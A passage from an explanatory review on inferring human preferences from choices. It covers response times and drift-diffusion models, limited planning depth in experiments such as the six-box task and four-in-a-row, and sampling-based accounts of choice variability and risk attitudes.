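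A further theorem covers nearly every environment in which each episode must end, but it has the stricter condition that the two functions must differ in how much weight they give the next step relative to the present one. Someone who looks two or more steps ahead weights these two steps equally, as does a perfectly patient person, so the theorem doesn't apply when an observer wants to give patient advice to someone who looks that far ahead. It does apply if the person looks only one step ahead.

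These results show that a wrong reward function can fit, but they don't show that an observer will usually choose it. Observing the person in another environment may also help. If Right gave the prize immediately, even someone who looks only one step ahead would reveal something about its value.

### What response times add

The time a person takes to choose is another clue to how they decided. Suppose a walker goes to the café on 60% of days and the restaurant on 40%. Let D be how much better the restaurant seems than the café on a given day, and assume the errors in D average out, so its average is the true difference. If D is −1 on the café days and +2 on the restaurant days, its average is +0.2, so the walker prefers the restaurant despite going there less often.

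We can't tell this from choices alone without further assumptions about the errors. But if people choose faster when the difference seems larger, the restaurant choices will be the fast ones. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove in *Time Will Tell* that response times can reveal a preference even if we don't assume a particular distribution of errors. The café must be at least as good as the restaurant for the walker if, for every time limit, the walker has chosen the café within that limit at least as often as the restaurant.

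To see why, note that a choice made within a given time means that D was at least some size z in one direction or the other. The condition therefore says that P(D ≤ −z) is at least P(D ≥ z) for every z. The true difference is

average of D = ∫ P(D ≥ z) dz − ∫ P(D ≤ −z) dz

with both integrals running from zero to infinity, so it can't be positive. In the example above, the restaurant leads at short time limits and the café leads at long ones. Neither passes the test, and the observer can't draw a conclusion.

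Limited search can make the test give the wrong answer. Suppose the walker prefers the restaurant but doesn't think of it on 60% of days, and goes straight to the café on those days. Café choices are then more common and faster, so the test indicates that the walker prefers the café. The theorem assumes that errors in D average out, but forgetting the restaurant always favors the café.

### Learning from choices and times together

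When people do compare both options, response times can separate a weak preference from a hasty decision. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, evidence grows at an average rate equal to the difference in value Δ until it reaches a threshold c in either direction. If we count choosing the better option as +1 and the worse one as −1, the average evidence at the end is c times the average choice. It is also Δ times the average response time, which gives

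average choice / average time = Δ / c

Suppose two people each choose the better option 73% of the time. One has a threshold (c) of 1 and sees a difference (Δ) of 1 point between the options, while the other has a threshold of 4 and sees a difference of 0.25. The second person takes 16 times as long on average. Choices alone reveal only the product c × Δ, but adding response times lets us calculate c and Δ separately. The threshold plays the role of β, so response times can separate β from the scale of the reward, provided everyone's evidence is equally noisy.

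*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this ratio to learn preferences over many options. Its example is an online shop whose customers skip almost everything, so their choices hardly distinguish mild from strong dislike. The table shows the effect for a threshold of 2. Its last column is derived from the model's large-sample variances.

| Difference in value | Better option chosen | Average time | Answers needed without times, relative to with times |
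|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.52 | 1.8 times as many |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 7 times as many |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.50 | 190 times as many |

The researchers fitted the model to participants in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated a system that learned each person's favorite option. The system consistently made fewer errors when it used response times. But the fitted model generated the simulated answers, so the simulation doesn't test whether people's response times follow the model.

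Later methods relax some of the requirements. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to complex reward functions and limits the harm from small errors in the model of response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system can't always adapt to new kinds of people from their choices alone, but can if it also has their response times. The paper assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which rules out differences in caution. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also assumes a shared threshold, but estimates it from the data. It recovers the average preference of an anonymous group, not each person's own.

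### When a slow choice is ambiguous

A slow choice may mean that the options are close in value, that the person is cautious, or that one option was hard to find. The drift-diffusion model allows for the first two explanations but not the third. Suppose the restaurant is 1 point better and the threshold is 2, so comparing the two places takes 1.52 units of time on average. If the walker first spends 6 units remembering the restaurant, an observer who counts those 6 units as comparison time will infer a difference of only 0.2 points.

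*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* allows for a fixed delay while a person reads the question, and ignoring this delay made little difference in its simulations. Search time is harder to remove because it varies with how well hidden the option is. Distraction causes a similar problem, and the paper suggests using eye tracking to check what people are paying attention to.

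A fast choice is ambiguous too, because the walker may strongly prefer the café or may never have thought of the restaurant. An observer could first measure response times with both places in view, so that the walker has nothing to search for, and use them to estimate the walker's preference and threshold. If the walker then takes extra time when the restaurant is out of sight, that is evidence of search.

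## How far ahead people search in planning tasks and games

Researchers who observe everyday behavior have to infer people's preferences and search habits at the same time. Experiments make this easier because psychologists can choose the rewards. If participants are trying to earn points, researchers can use their mistakes to study how they plan, and test whether limited search explains those mistakes better than random noise.

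Researchers still can't observe planning directly. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that the main method is to fit a model to people's choices and check how well it predicts them. Most of these models search a decision tree, which branches at every choice. Eight choices in a row between two options give 256 paths, and four among thirty options give 810,000. People have to leave most of a large tree unexplored, and experiments can show which parts they tend to skip.

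### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 people to move between six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two others, and each move gained or lost money. Some moves led to a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group, and the rest were worth 140, 20 or −20 pence. People first learned the map, then planned sequences of two to eight moves.

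Huys and colleagues wanted to know whether people stop searching a path when they reach a loss, which the researchers call pruning. For example, a path with a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 has a total of 40, but someone who stops at the loss sees only −100.

The model without limited search evaluated every path to the end and then chose with Boltzmann noise. The action it valued most was the one people took 77% of the time. The next model stopped searching with probability p at each step. Averaging over every possible stopping point was impractical, so Huys and colleagues used the approximation

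Q(s, a) = r + (1 − p) × max Q(s′, b)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. This is also the formula for discounting by a factor of 1 − p per step. The fit therefore can't distinguish a person who often stops searching from one who cares less about later money.

Giving large losses their own stopping probability helps separate limited search from ordinary discounting, which doesn't make later rewards count less after a loss than after a gain. If the probability of stopping after a large loss is 0.5, a path that loses 100 and then gains 140 is worth −100 + 0.5 × 140 = −30, so the person prefers a path that breaks even. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated stopping probability was higher after large losses than after other moves.

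People might also avoid these paths because losses matter more to them than equal gains. Someone who considers the whole path but treats the loss of 100 as a loss of 240 would also value the path at −100. Huys and colleagues therefore estimated how much each gain and loss mattered to people. The large losses counted about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, but adding pruning to the model still improved its fit, so loss aversion explained only part of the avoidance.

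People pruned about as much when it lost them money as when it didn't. In the group with losses of 140, at least one of the best paths always avoided the large loss, but in the other groups the best path sometimes went through it. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex. A resource-rational planner should have pruned less when pruning lost money.

Huys and colleagues' best model predicted 91% of choices, but it combined limited search with a learned attraction to places that had been rewarding before. In one box, people with a single move left could gain 20 or lose 20, and they took the loss about 40% of the time. A short search doesn't explain this mistake, because looking one step ahead was enough to avoid it. Huys and colleagues attribute it to the learned attraction, since the same losing move led on to a gain of 140 when more moves were left.

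People went against the full look-ahead model on 23% of choices, and the best model failed to predict 9%. Stopping early and learned attraction together therefore account for roughly three fifths of the departures, and the rest is left to noise. The best model's 91% accuracy doesn't show how much of this comes from search and how much from attraction. Huys and colleagues also calculated that accuracy from the same choices they had used to fit the model, although they penalized extra parameters when comparing models.

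### Less time, shallower plans

*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether time pressure makes people plan fewer steps ahead. In each trial, the 30 participants made two choices in a row to reach one of four final states, only one of which contained a point. Each choice led to its common result 70% of the time and to a rare one otherwise. The point moved about every five trials. Half the participants had two seconds for each response, and the others had 0.7 seconds.

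The table shows what people should do after winning a point, depending on how far ahead they plan. Someone who plans both steps aims for the final state where they just won the point. Someone who plans only one step aims for the middle state they passed through on the way, because they have learned to associate it with reward. Someone who relies entirely on habit repeats the first choice.

| Results of the two choices on the last trial | Plans two steps | Plans one step, then uses habit | Habit only |
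|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

The learned value of the middle state serves as V̂, the estimate of value beyond the planning horizon. Keramati and colleagues point out that without it, a one-step planner would have no preference, because the middle stage gives no reward.

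The two-step pattern was stronger in the group with more time. The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group, but only after rewarded trials. In the best-fitting model, both groups mixed two-step and one-step planning for the first choice, and the hurried group relied more on one-step planning.

More noise alone would not produce this result. Lowering β moves every probability of repeating a choice towards 50%, which weakens all the patterns in the table, so it can't make the one-step pattern stronger. The experiment is therefore good evidence that time pressure changes how people plan, even if it also makes them more careless.

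The difference could have other causes, however. The hurried group completed 500 trials and the other group 350, so the hurried group had more practice and more chance to form habits. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a dispute about a simpler two-stage version of the task, where people who seem to act from habit may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works, or a sophisticated kind of habit may look like planning. The same could be true of the longer task.

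### Measuring depth in four-in-a-row

Keramati and colleagues' task allows at most two steps of planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game that allows much deeper planning. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

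Their model chooses a move as follows:

1. The player overlooks some patterns on the board at random, such as three pieces in a row with an empty square at the end.
2. The player imagines each legal move and scores the resulting position by adding up the patterns they noticed, with some random error.
3. The player discards moves that score much worse than the best one.
4. The player follows the most promising line of play to its end, imagines the next moves there, and updates the earlier scores on the assumption that both sides play their best moves.
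5. After each round of search, the player either stops, with a fixed probability, or extends the most promising line again.
6. The player makes the move with the best score, apart from an occasional random move.

To estimate a person's planning depth, van Opheusden and colleagues look for the values of this model's ten parameters that make the person's moves most probable. Calculating that probability exactly is too difficult, so they estimate it by comparing the person's moves with simulated ones. They then run the fitted model ten times in each of 5,482 positions from real games and record the length of the line of play it considers best. The average length is the person's planning depth, which depends mostly on the stopping probability in step 5.

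The version without deeper search was the full model stopped after its first round. It scores each legal move and picks the best, but it still overlooks patterns, misjudges positions and sometimes moves at random. Comparing the two models is a fairer test of search than a comparison with perfect play, because both can make mistakes. The full model was better at predicting moves that had not been used to fit it. It correctly predicted 40.8% of moves in games between 40 people, who usually had many squares to choose from.

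Eye movements and response times also support the model. It explored many of the same squares that ten players looked at while thinking (average correlation 0.54). When given a rule for stopping once further search was unlikely to change the move, it also predicted how long people took (average correlation 0.35). Van Opheusden and colleagues had fitted the model only to people's choices, so these results are evidence that it captures something about how people think.

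### What players gain from practice

In another experiment, 30 people played the game over five sessions. Their average Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. A player rated 90 points above an opponent should score about 63% against them.

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the gain from practice. Deeper search added 36 points and overlooking fewer patterns added 46, while slightly worse scoring of positions subtracted 7. These contributions add up to 75 points rather than the full 90. They also describe only the improvement, and the errors that remained after practice might have a different mix of causes. Even so, limited search and missed patterns both had sizable effects.

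A missed pattern is a random error, but it differs from Boltzmann noise. Players sometimes fail to complete four in a row when doing so would win immediately. Under the Boltzmann model, this would be one of the rarest mistakes because it loses so much. In most of the examples that van Opheusden and colleagues examined, players never looked at the square they needed. They overlooked the best option, like the walker who doesn't think of the restaurant, rather than considering and rejecting it.

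The estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, it rose by nearly one move over 100 games. The app users also got better at scoring positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory players.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate these results to a long debate about whether experts mainly recognize patterns or look further ahead. The two abilities may support each other. Experienced players reconstructed important patterns from memory more accurately than novices, and players searched deeper in later sessions even though they moved slightly faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice helps players judge each position faster, which leaves time to consider more of them.

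When the time limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds per move, people's estimated search depth increased by about 0.6 moves, but they played no better because they also overlooked more patterns. An observer who expects errors caused by limited search to disappear when people have longer to think could therefore miss a real change in how far they search.

### Making people pay to look ahead

Choices reveal little about the order in which someone considers their options. In one three-move task with hidden rewards, a player could take eight routes but could examine the rewards in more than 2.7 billion orders. The 95 participants guided a cartoon spider through a web where each stop gained or lost them 5 or 10 points. To make planning visible, researchers let them click on a stop to reveal its value, but each click took three seconds.

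People continued along the path that looked best so far on about 82% of clicks, compared with 52% for a simulated player who clicked at random. On average, they earned only 0.9 points less per round than the best possible strategy would with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 points more than random clicking.

In later versions, the researchers moved the largest gains and losses. When these were at the start of each path, people tended to compare the first steps of several paths. When the largest gains and losses were at the end and people could click anywhere, they tended to look there first. A fixed depth limit would not predict this, because people ignored nearby rewards to check distant ones.

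This flexible searching contrasts with the reflexive pruning in Huys and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the tasks make different demands. In the clicking task, revealed values stay on the screen, whereas people moving between the six boxes had to remember the map. Clicking also makes each step of planning deliberate and may change how people plan. Participants in the clicking task weren't completely flexible, since they worked forward from the start more often than an ideal planner would when large rewards could be anywhere.

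Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Eluchans and colleagues as further evidence that people adjust their planning depth to the demands of a task. An observer who assumes that a person has the same search budget in every situation may therefore be wrong, even if limited search is the correct explanation for the person's errors.

### Planning in a simplified world

People can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem before they start planning. This idea comes from value-guided construal, a 2022 theory by Ho and colleagues, and is the basis for the simulated drivers with limited attention described earlier. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake a car when another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked by the road.

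Suppose a plan that accounts for the first two cars is worth 50 points, and keeping each car in mind takes 1 point of effort. The net value is then 48. Adding the parked car doesn't improve the plan, so the net value falls to 47. If ignoring the car in the passing lane lowers the plan's value to 20, keeping only the first car in mind has a net value of 19. The driver does best to remember the first two cars and forget the parked one.

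*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses a version in which the driver chooses what to remember by a Boltzmann rule with β set to 1. Without any other bias, the driver is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the best representation as the one with all three cars. The noise affects what the driver thinks about, and the driver then plans optimally for the resulting simplified world.

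### Search plus noise

None of these models replaces noise with search. Each keeps some randomness, as the table shows.

| Task | Limit on planning | What stays random |
|---|---|---|
| Six boxes | Stops early, especially after large losses | Boltzmann choice |
| Two choices under time pressure | Plans one or two steps, then may use habit | Boltzmann choice |
| Four-in-a-row | Stops early and discards poor moves | Missed patterns, noisy scores and occasional random moves |
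| Clicking to reveal rewards | Stops when more clicks aren't worth the wait | Boltzmann choice of clicks and occasional random clicks |

The results therefore favor a combination of limited search and noise over noise alone, but they don't show that people would choose perfectly if they could search long enough. The fitted noise also doesn't measure how often people slip, because if a model gets the order of someone's search slightly wrong, its prediction errors make the person look more random than they are.

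Snider and colleagues (2015) asked people to trace the most rewarding path through a pattern of disks scrolling down a touchscreen, with larger disks worth more. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people who were short of time preferred to look less far ahead or update their plans less often rather than calculate less precisely. A smaller search budget would therefore describe these people better than a lower β.

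### Chess as a hard case

Chess players have around thirty legal moves at each turn, and experts know thousands of patterns that are hard to write into a model. Van Opheusden and colleagues chose a simpler game partly because researchers have had difficulty building cognitive models that predict individual chess players' moves.

In Jacob and colleagues' chess test, a model of players' instinctive moves predicted their choices with 42% accuracy without any search. Adding a fitted search budget raised this only to 44%, but the small gain doesn't by itself show that human players hardly search.

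That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model trained to copy human moves learns from the moves people made after thinking. Suppose strong players find a certain three-move combination by working it out. A network trained on enough of their games can learn to predict the first move from the position without searching. The players' search is already reflected in the data, so adding search to the model may improve its predictions only slightly. The two-point gain measures how much search improves the predictions of a model that has already learned to copy people, not how much search contributed to the people's moves.

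A better test is to change how much people can search. A model trained to copy moves from slow games gives no basis for predicting different moves when players have only a few seconds, unless its training data also included fast games. A search model should predict that moves requiring long calculations will become rarer while obvious ones stay common. The search budgets that Jacob and colleagues fitted were larger for slower games, which is weak evidence for this prediction.

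Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, find that players tend to think longer when they have more to gain from it. We would expect this if players decide when a search is worth the effort. Recognizing an unfamiliar pattern might also take longer, so thinking times alone don't rule out that players rely mostly on recognition.

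When a model without search predicts that a chess player will lose their queen, we can't tell from the prediction whether the player wanted to lose it or failed to see the threat. A tutor has to know which is true to help the player.

### How far to trust the estimates

The estimated planning depth depends on which patterns the model treats as visible at a glance. If a player recognizes a pattern that wins two moves later but the model's scoring doesn't include it, the model may have to search two moves further to reproduce the player's choice, which makes the estimate too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried 22 alternative versions of their model, and stronger players had greater planning depth in every version for which they could calculate it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that players use patterns missing from every version.

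The evidence that practice deepens search is stronger than the evidence for how many moves ahead players look. The main model estimates four to six moves, more than players reported or earlier studies found, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, but players' choices don't show exactly when it should stop.

Noise and values are also hard to separate, as in the Boltzmann model. In the four-in-a-row model, doubling the random error has the same effect as halving both the importance of every pattern and the threshold for discarding moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore fix the size of the random error and estimate everything else relative to it.

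Researchers also design these tasks to need planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues wanted a game in which strong play requires thinking several steps ahead, and Huys and colleagues trained people until they could reliably navigate the map. Such tasks can show that limited search causes errors, but they can't show how often it does in daily life. But *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, which uses four-in-a-row to study age differences, argues that tasks with few states and actions make it hard to separate thinking ahead from judging positions or paying attention.

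Every depth estimate also assumes that people want to earn points or win. Huys et al. and Keramati et al. paid people partly by results, but van Opheusden et al. paid their laboratory players $12 an hour however well they played. Someone who didn't much care about winning might search less or make careless moves, which would show up in the model as a difference in planning or attention.

A person's search budget in one task may not apply in another. Kim and colleagues note that estimates from laboratory tasks often vary between sessions and correlate weakly with questionnaires. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a model's settings to each person's games. With those settings, the model predicted 58.6% of the same person's choices between two moves in difficult positions, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence of consistency, but only within one game.

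Links with personality are also tentative. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, people with more symptoms of mild depression pruned more after large losses, but all the participants were healthy and pruning wasn't related to neuroticism. Kim and colleagues found correlations between their measures of planning depth and self-reported anxiety and impulsive movement. Neither result shows that a person who plans only a short way ahead in one task will do the same in another.

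## Choice variability in tasks that need little search

Choosing between two gambles printed on a screen requires no looking ahead and involves no hidden information, yet people still choose inconsistently. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two gambles have similar average payoffs, people reverse their choice about 25% of the time when they see the same pair again. Unexplored branches of a decision tree can't explain these reversals, so a budget model must include a different limit. The main candidate is the sample budget, the number of possible outcomes a person imagines before choosing.

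### Deciding from one sample

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. Suppose the driver's knowledge of the traffic implies a 70% chance that the bridge is faster, but the driver can't access that number directly. They can only imagine particular traffic conditions, in proportion to how likely they think each one is, and take the route that is faster in most of them.

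A driver who imagines one set of conditions picks the bridge 70% of the time, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The driver is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who always takes the bridge.

That loss can be worth accepting if samples take time. Suppose a right choice gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and each choice takes two seconds to carry out. Choices range from lopsided to close, with every probability equally likely. The table shows the average results.

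| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Points per minute, 0.4 seconds per sample | Points per minute, 0.1 seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 71% | 6.4 | 10.3 |

Unlimited samples would raise accuracy only to 75%, so the first sample provides most of the benefit. With these payoffs, one sample is best unless carrying out a choice takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory experiments but call this speculation.

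The argument for very small samples depends on a long run of quick choices, where time spent on one choice delays the next. Someone who thinks about lunch for another second while walking doesn't end up with fewer lunches to choose. For such choices, very small samples make sense only if thinking is unpleasant or tiring as well as slow.

### Do people use so few samples?

Raising the stakes should affect a one-sample chooser and a Boltzmann chooser differently. A driver who always draws one sample picks the bridge 70% of the time, however much time it saves. A Boltzmann chooser who gets one point for a correct choice needs a β of about 2.1 to pick the bridge that often. If the prize rises to ten points and β stays the same, this chooser picks the bridge more than 99.9% of the time.

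Vul and colleagues reanalyzed 25 experiments on probability matching and found that people chose the likelier option more often when doing so was worth more money. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61. This result doesn't fit a model in which people always draw one sample, but it fits both a model in which they can adjust the number of samples and the Boltzmann model. The researchers also estimated the number of samples from the choices themselves, so the correlation isn't evidence for sampling over random error.

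Patterns across several answers are more informative. Vul and colleagues describe data from more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven test objects. On average, their answers nearly matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule. But each person's seven answers looked as if they came from the same one or few rules. Independent slips would have made those answers less consistent with each other. A person who reuses a small sample of rules makes related errors, even if chance determined which rules were in the sample.

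When people estimate the same quantity twice, their errors are partly independent, and the errors become less alike as more time passes between the guesses. We would expect this if people gradually forget their first sample and draw another.

Other findings are ambiguous. When people are asked how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their answers vary about as much as an ideal reasoner's uncertainty would predict. Each person might know the full range of baking times and draw one sample from it, or might remember only a few cakes. If they remember only a few, their answers vary because of limited knowledge rather than limited thinking time.

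There is also evidence against simple sampling. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) compared models of how people combine what they see with prior information. They rejected both probability matching and averaging samples in favor of a model in which people use a noisy version of the whole distribution. Vul and colleagues limit their own claim, noting that people seem to use many more samples when they judge how likely something is, and that simple perception and movement often come close to the ideal.

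Independent sampling also doesn't explain how errors drift. Sanborn and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a person tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times. Each error depended on earlier ones. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but a few were very large. They propose that people move from one idea to a similar one, with occasional jumps, instead of drawing each sample independently. A model of this kind predicted most people's price forecasts better than models without sampling. The model still needs to be extended to choices between options that people value differently, and most of the evidence about drift comes from numerical estimates.

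If choices drift in the same way, an observer who treats each one as independent will become too confident. For example, if neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, twenty estimates give about as much information about a person's average as seven independent ones.

### Errors made while combining evidence

Random error may also enter before the final choice. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments with 63 people in total for *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. Participants saw sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, at about three per second, and then named which of two or three "decks" each sequence came from. The tilt of each pattern gave weak evidence about the deck.

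A participant could misperceive a tilt, make an error while interpreting and adding up the evidence, or reach the right total and still choose the wrong deck. The researchers modeled the last kind of error with the Boltzmann rule, using the total evidence for each deck as that deck's value. These errors should be equally large for short and long sequences, whereas errors in adding up evidence should accumulate. The measured variability rose almost linearly with the number of patterns.

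The second experiment tested perception separately by sometimes having people judge only the last pattern. Their threshold for distinguishing tilts was about 2.4 degrees. It would have had to be about 21 degrees for perception to have caused all their errors in the main task.

When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources together for choices between two decks, interpreting and combining the evidence accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. The final choice accounted for about 5% and 3%. These percentages are shares of variability, not of wrong answers. On their own, errors in combining evidence would make people miss the best choice on 13% to 16% of trials, and errors in the final choice would do so on about 3%.

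An observer using the Boltzmann model would therefore need a different β for each sequence length. Going from 4 patterns to 16 roughly doubles the typical size of the accumulated error, so β would have to fall by about half. The person is just as careful and as interested in the answer, but has more steps at which to go wrong.

In the third experiment, each sequence appeared more than once without the participants knowing. When a sequence repeats, systematic errors should recur more often than random ones. About a third of the excess variability was systematic, and the rest was random. One systematic error was giving too much weight to the most recent patterns.

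Drugowitsch and colleagues mention that drawing too few samples could produce that random part. But information might also fade in memory, or the patterns might arrive faster than people can process them. The researchers point out that showing the patterns faster should reduce variability if memory is the problem and increase it if processing speed is, but they leave the question open. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, a later paper by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, reports a similar shortfall. Participants were right 77% of the time, compared with 87% for an ideal observer with equally imperfect vision.

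Learning about rewards seems to involve the same kind of error. Sanborn and colleagues describe a task in which people repeatedly chose between options whose payoffs slowly changed. The best-fitting model added noise each time a person updated an option's value. The researchers who ran the task attributed most choices of the option with the lower learned value to this noise rather than deliberate exploration.

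### When a wrong rule looks like noise

In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue that much apparent randomness comes from people using a fixed but inaccurate method. They imagine a politician with a steady approval rating of 60% who pays for two polls every week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll nine times the weight, but the politician takes a simple average.

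The week-to-week standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and about 2.6 points for the simple average. The same two polls would always lead the politician to the same estimate, so nothing in the politician's reasoning is random. But an analyst who sees only the estimates might conclude that the politician is bad at arithmetic and makes random mistakes.

A fixed method can also produce errors without any noise. In another of Beck and colleagues' examples, a system recognizes handwritten digits using a simplified description of how each digit changes when rotated. The description works for small rotations, but for larger ones a clear 2 can match the description of a 3 better than that of a 2. The errors look random to anyone who isn't tracking the rotation.

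Repeating exactly the same problem exposes errors like these, as in the third experiment with the striped patterns. But relying on repetition can lead researchers to underestimate the effect of a wrong method. Beck and colleagues simulated a detector designed for stripes with the wrong spacing. Its responses had a standard deviation 54 times that of the best detector, although the only randomness was faint noise in the image. If such noise comes from a person's own eyes or brain, it changes on every repetition, and so do the resulting errors. Some of the two thirds that Drugowitsch and colleagues classified as random could therefore be small amounts of noise amplified by a poor method.

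*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing the method and the precision separately by comparing good and bad methods, each carried out both precisely and imprecisely. Researchers who compare only the methods may mistake imprecision for a bad method.

### Variability that serves a purpose

Some variable choices aren't mistakes. Suppose a walker is in town for six lunches. A familiar café is worth 5 points per lunch, and a new restaurant is equally likely to be worth 3 or 6. For a single lunch, the café is better by half a point on average. Over six lunches, trying the restaurant first and then eating at whichever place is better earns 32 points on average, compared with 30 for always going to the café.

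An observer who considers only today's lunch will treat the restaurant visit as an error or as a sign that the walker already prefers it. The correct action value also includes what the walker will learn from the visit.

Psychologists call this directed exploration. People may also explore by making their choices more variable, which is called random exploration. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) studied both in a game with two slot machines. The first four plays were fixed in advance, and participants then had either one or six free choices. On the first free choice, they were more likely to pick the machine with the lower average so far if they had six choices left rather than one.

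Each set of four opening plays appeared twice, several minutes apart. If someone picks the worse-looking machine 20% of the time purely by chance, their two answers should differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If they pick it only in response to particular patterns of payoffs, the two answers should always agree. The 65 participants fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a consistent response to what people had seen, and up to 86% was random. The 86% is an upper limit because participants' mood or recent games might also have affected their choices. Both parts increased in proportion when exploration became more valuable.

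People seem to explore randomly by giving known rewards less influence, and not mainly by cutting their deliberation short. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions...*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the drift-diffusion model to test whether random exploration comes from thinking less before choosing, which would lower the model's threshold. Their results instead pointed to a weaker signal, meaning that differences in reward had less influence relative to the noise.

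Exploration and imprecise learning can also change in opposite directions. In one condition of *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, participants chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other two conditions. A single β fitted to their choices would have combined the two changes.

Being unpredictable can also be useful against an opponent. Sanborn and colleagues give the example of a soccer penalty. Suppose the kicker scores 90% of the time when the goalkeeper dives to the wrong side. When the goalkeeper dives to the correct side, the kicker scores 70% of the time when aiming right but only 50% when aiming left. The kicker's best strategy is to choose a side at random, aiming right two-thirds of the time, which gives a 77% chance of scoring whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

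If the goalkeeper also plays their best strategy, both sides are equally good for the kicker. The Boltzmann model then predicts an even split at every β, so an observer who uses it would infer from the two-to-one split that the kicker likes the right side better. A short search doesn't explain the split either.

### Gambles with an obvious answer

Gambles provide a sharper test of what people sample. Sanborn and colleagues compare a gamble offering a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 with one offering a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. In two studies of such pairs, people answered inconsistently only about 2% and 5% of the time.

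If one gamble is better than another in every respect, it might be worth £1 more on average. A 55% chance of £10 is also worth £1 more on average than a certain £4.50. For someone who cares only about average payoffs, the Boltzmann model predicts the same error rate for both pairs, but people are much more consistent when one option is better in every respect.

Simple sampling also explains these choices poorly. Someone who imagined one outcome of each gamble and tossed a coin after a tie would choose the worse gamble 49% of the time. They would need to imagine hundreds of outcomes of each gamble to choose as consistently as people do. People presumably compare the printed probabilities directly instead. Another explanation for variable choices is that a person's attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next. They would still choose the better gamble here every time, but their less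 obvious choices could change.

### Is caution a preference?

Economists usually treat a person's attitude to risk as a preference. They assume that someone who turns down a gamble for a smaller certain amount gains less from each extra pound as the total grows. But a person who just wants as much money as possible can make the same choice if they rely on a small sample.

Suppose this person can have £3 for certain or a 10% chance of £40, which is worth £4 on average. They imagine the gamble five times. There is a 59% chance that they imagine no wins and take the £3. A Boltzmann observer who doesn't know about the sampling infers that the person values the certain £3 more than the gamble. If the observer describes the value of x pounds as x^a, then a must be below about 0.89 to fit this inference, although the true value of a is 1.

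If the gains are changed to losses, the person can lose £3 for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing £40. They imagine no losses 59% of the time and take the gamble. To the observer, they now seem to seek out risk, even though what they want hasn't changed.

Sampling can also have the opposite effect. Vul and colleagues note that a few samples will often miss a rare disaster, and suggest that people may compensate by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than they occur. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* likewise proposes that extreme events come to mind easily because this is a rational use of limited time. A person may therefore look cautious only because they think about disasters too often.

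*Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* finds a similar split among models that limit mental effort. If precise beliefs take effort, people should judge probabilities as less extreme than they are, as experiments on risky choice have reported. If unpredictable beliefs take effort, people should underestimate rare events, as they do when they learn about gambles from experience. To predict a particular attitude to risk from a limit on thinking, researchers must therefore also specify what comes to mind or which kind of belief takes effort.

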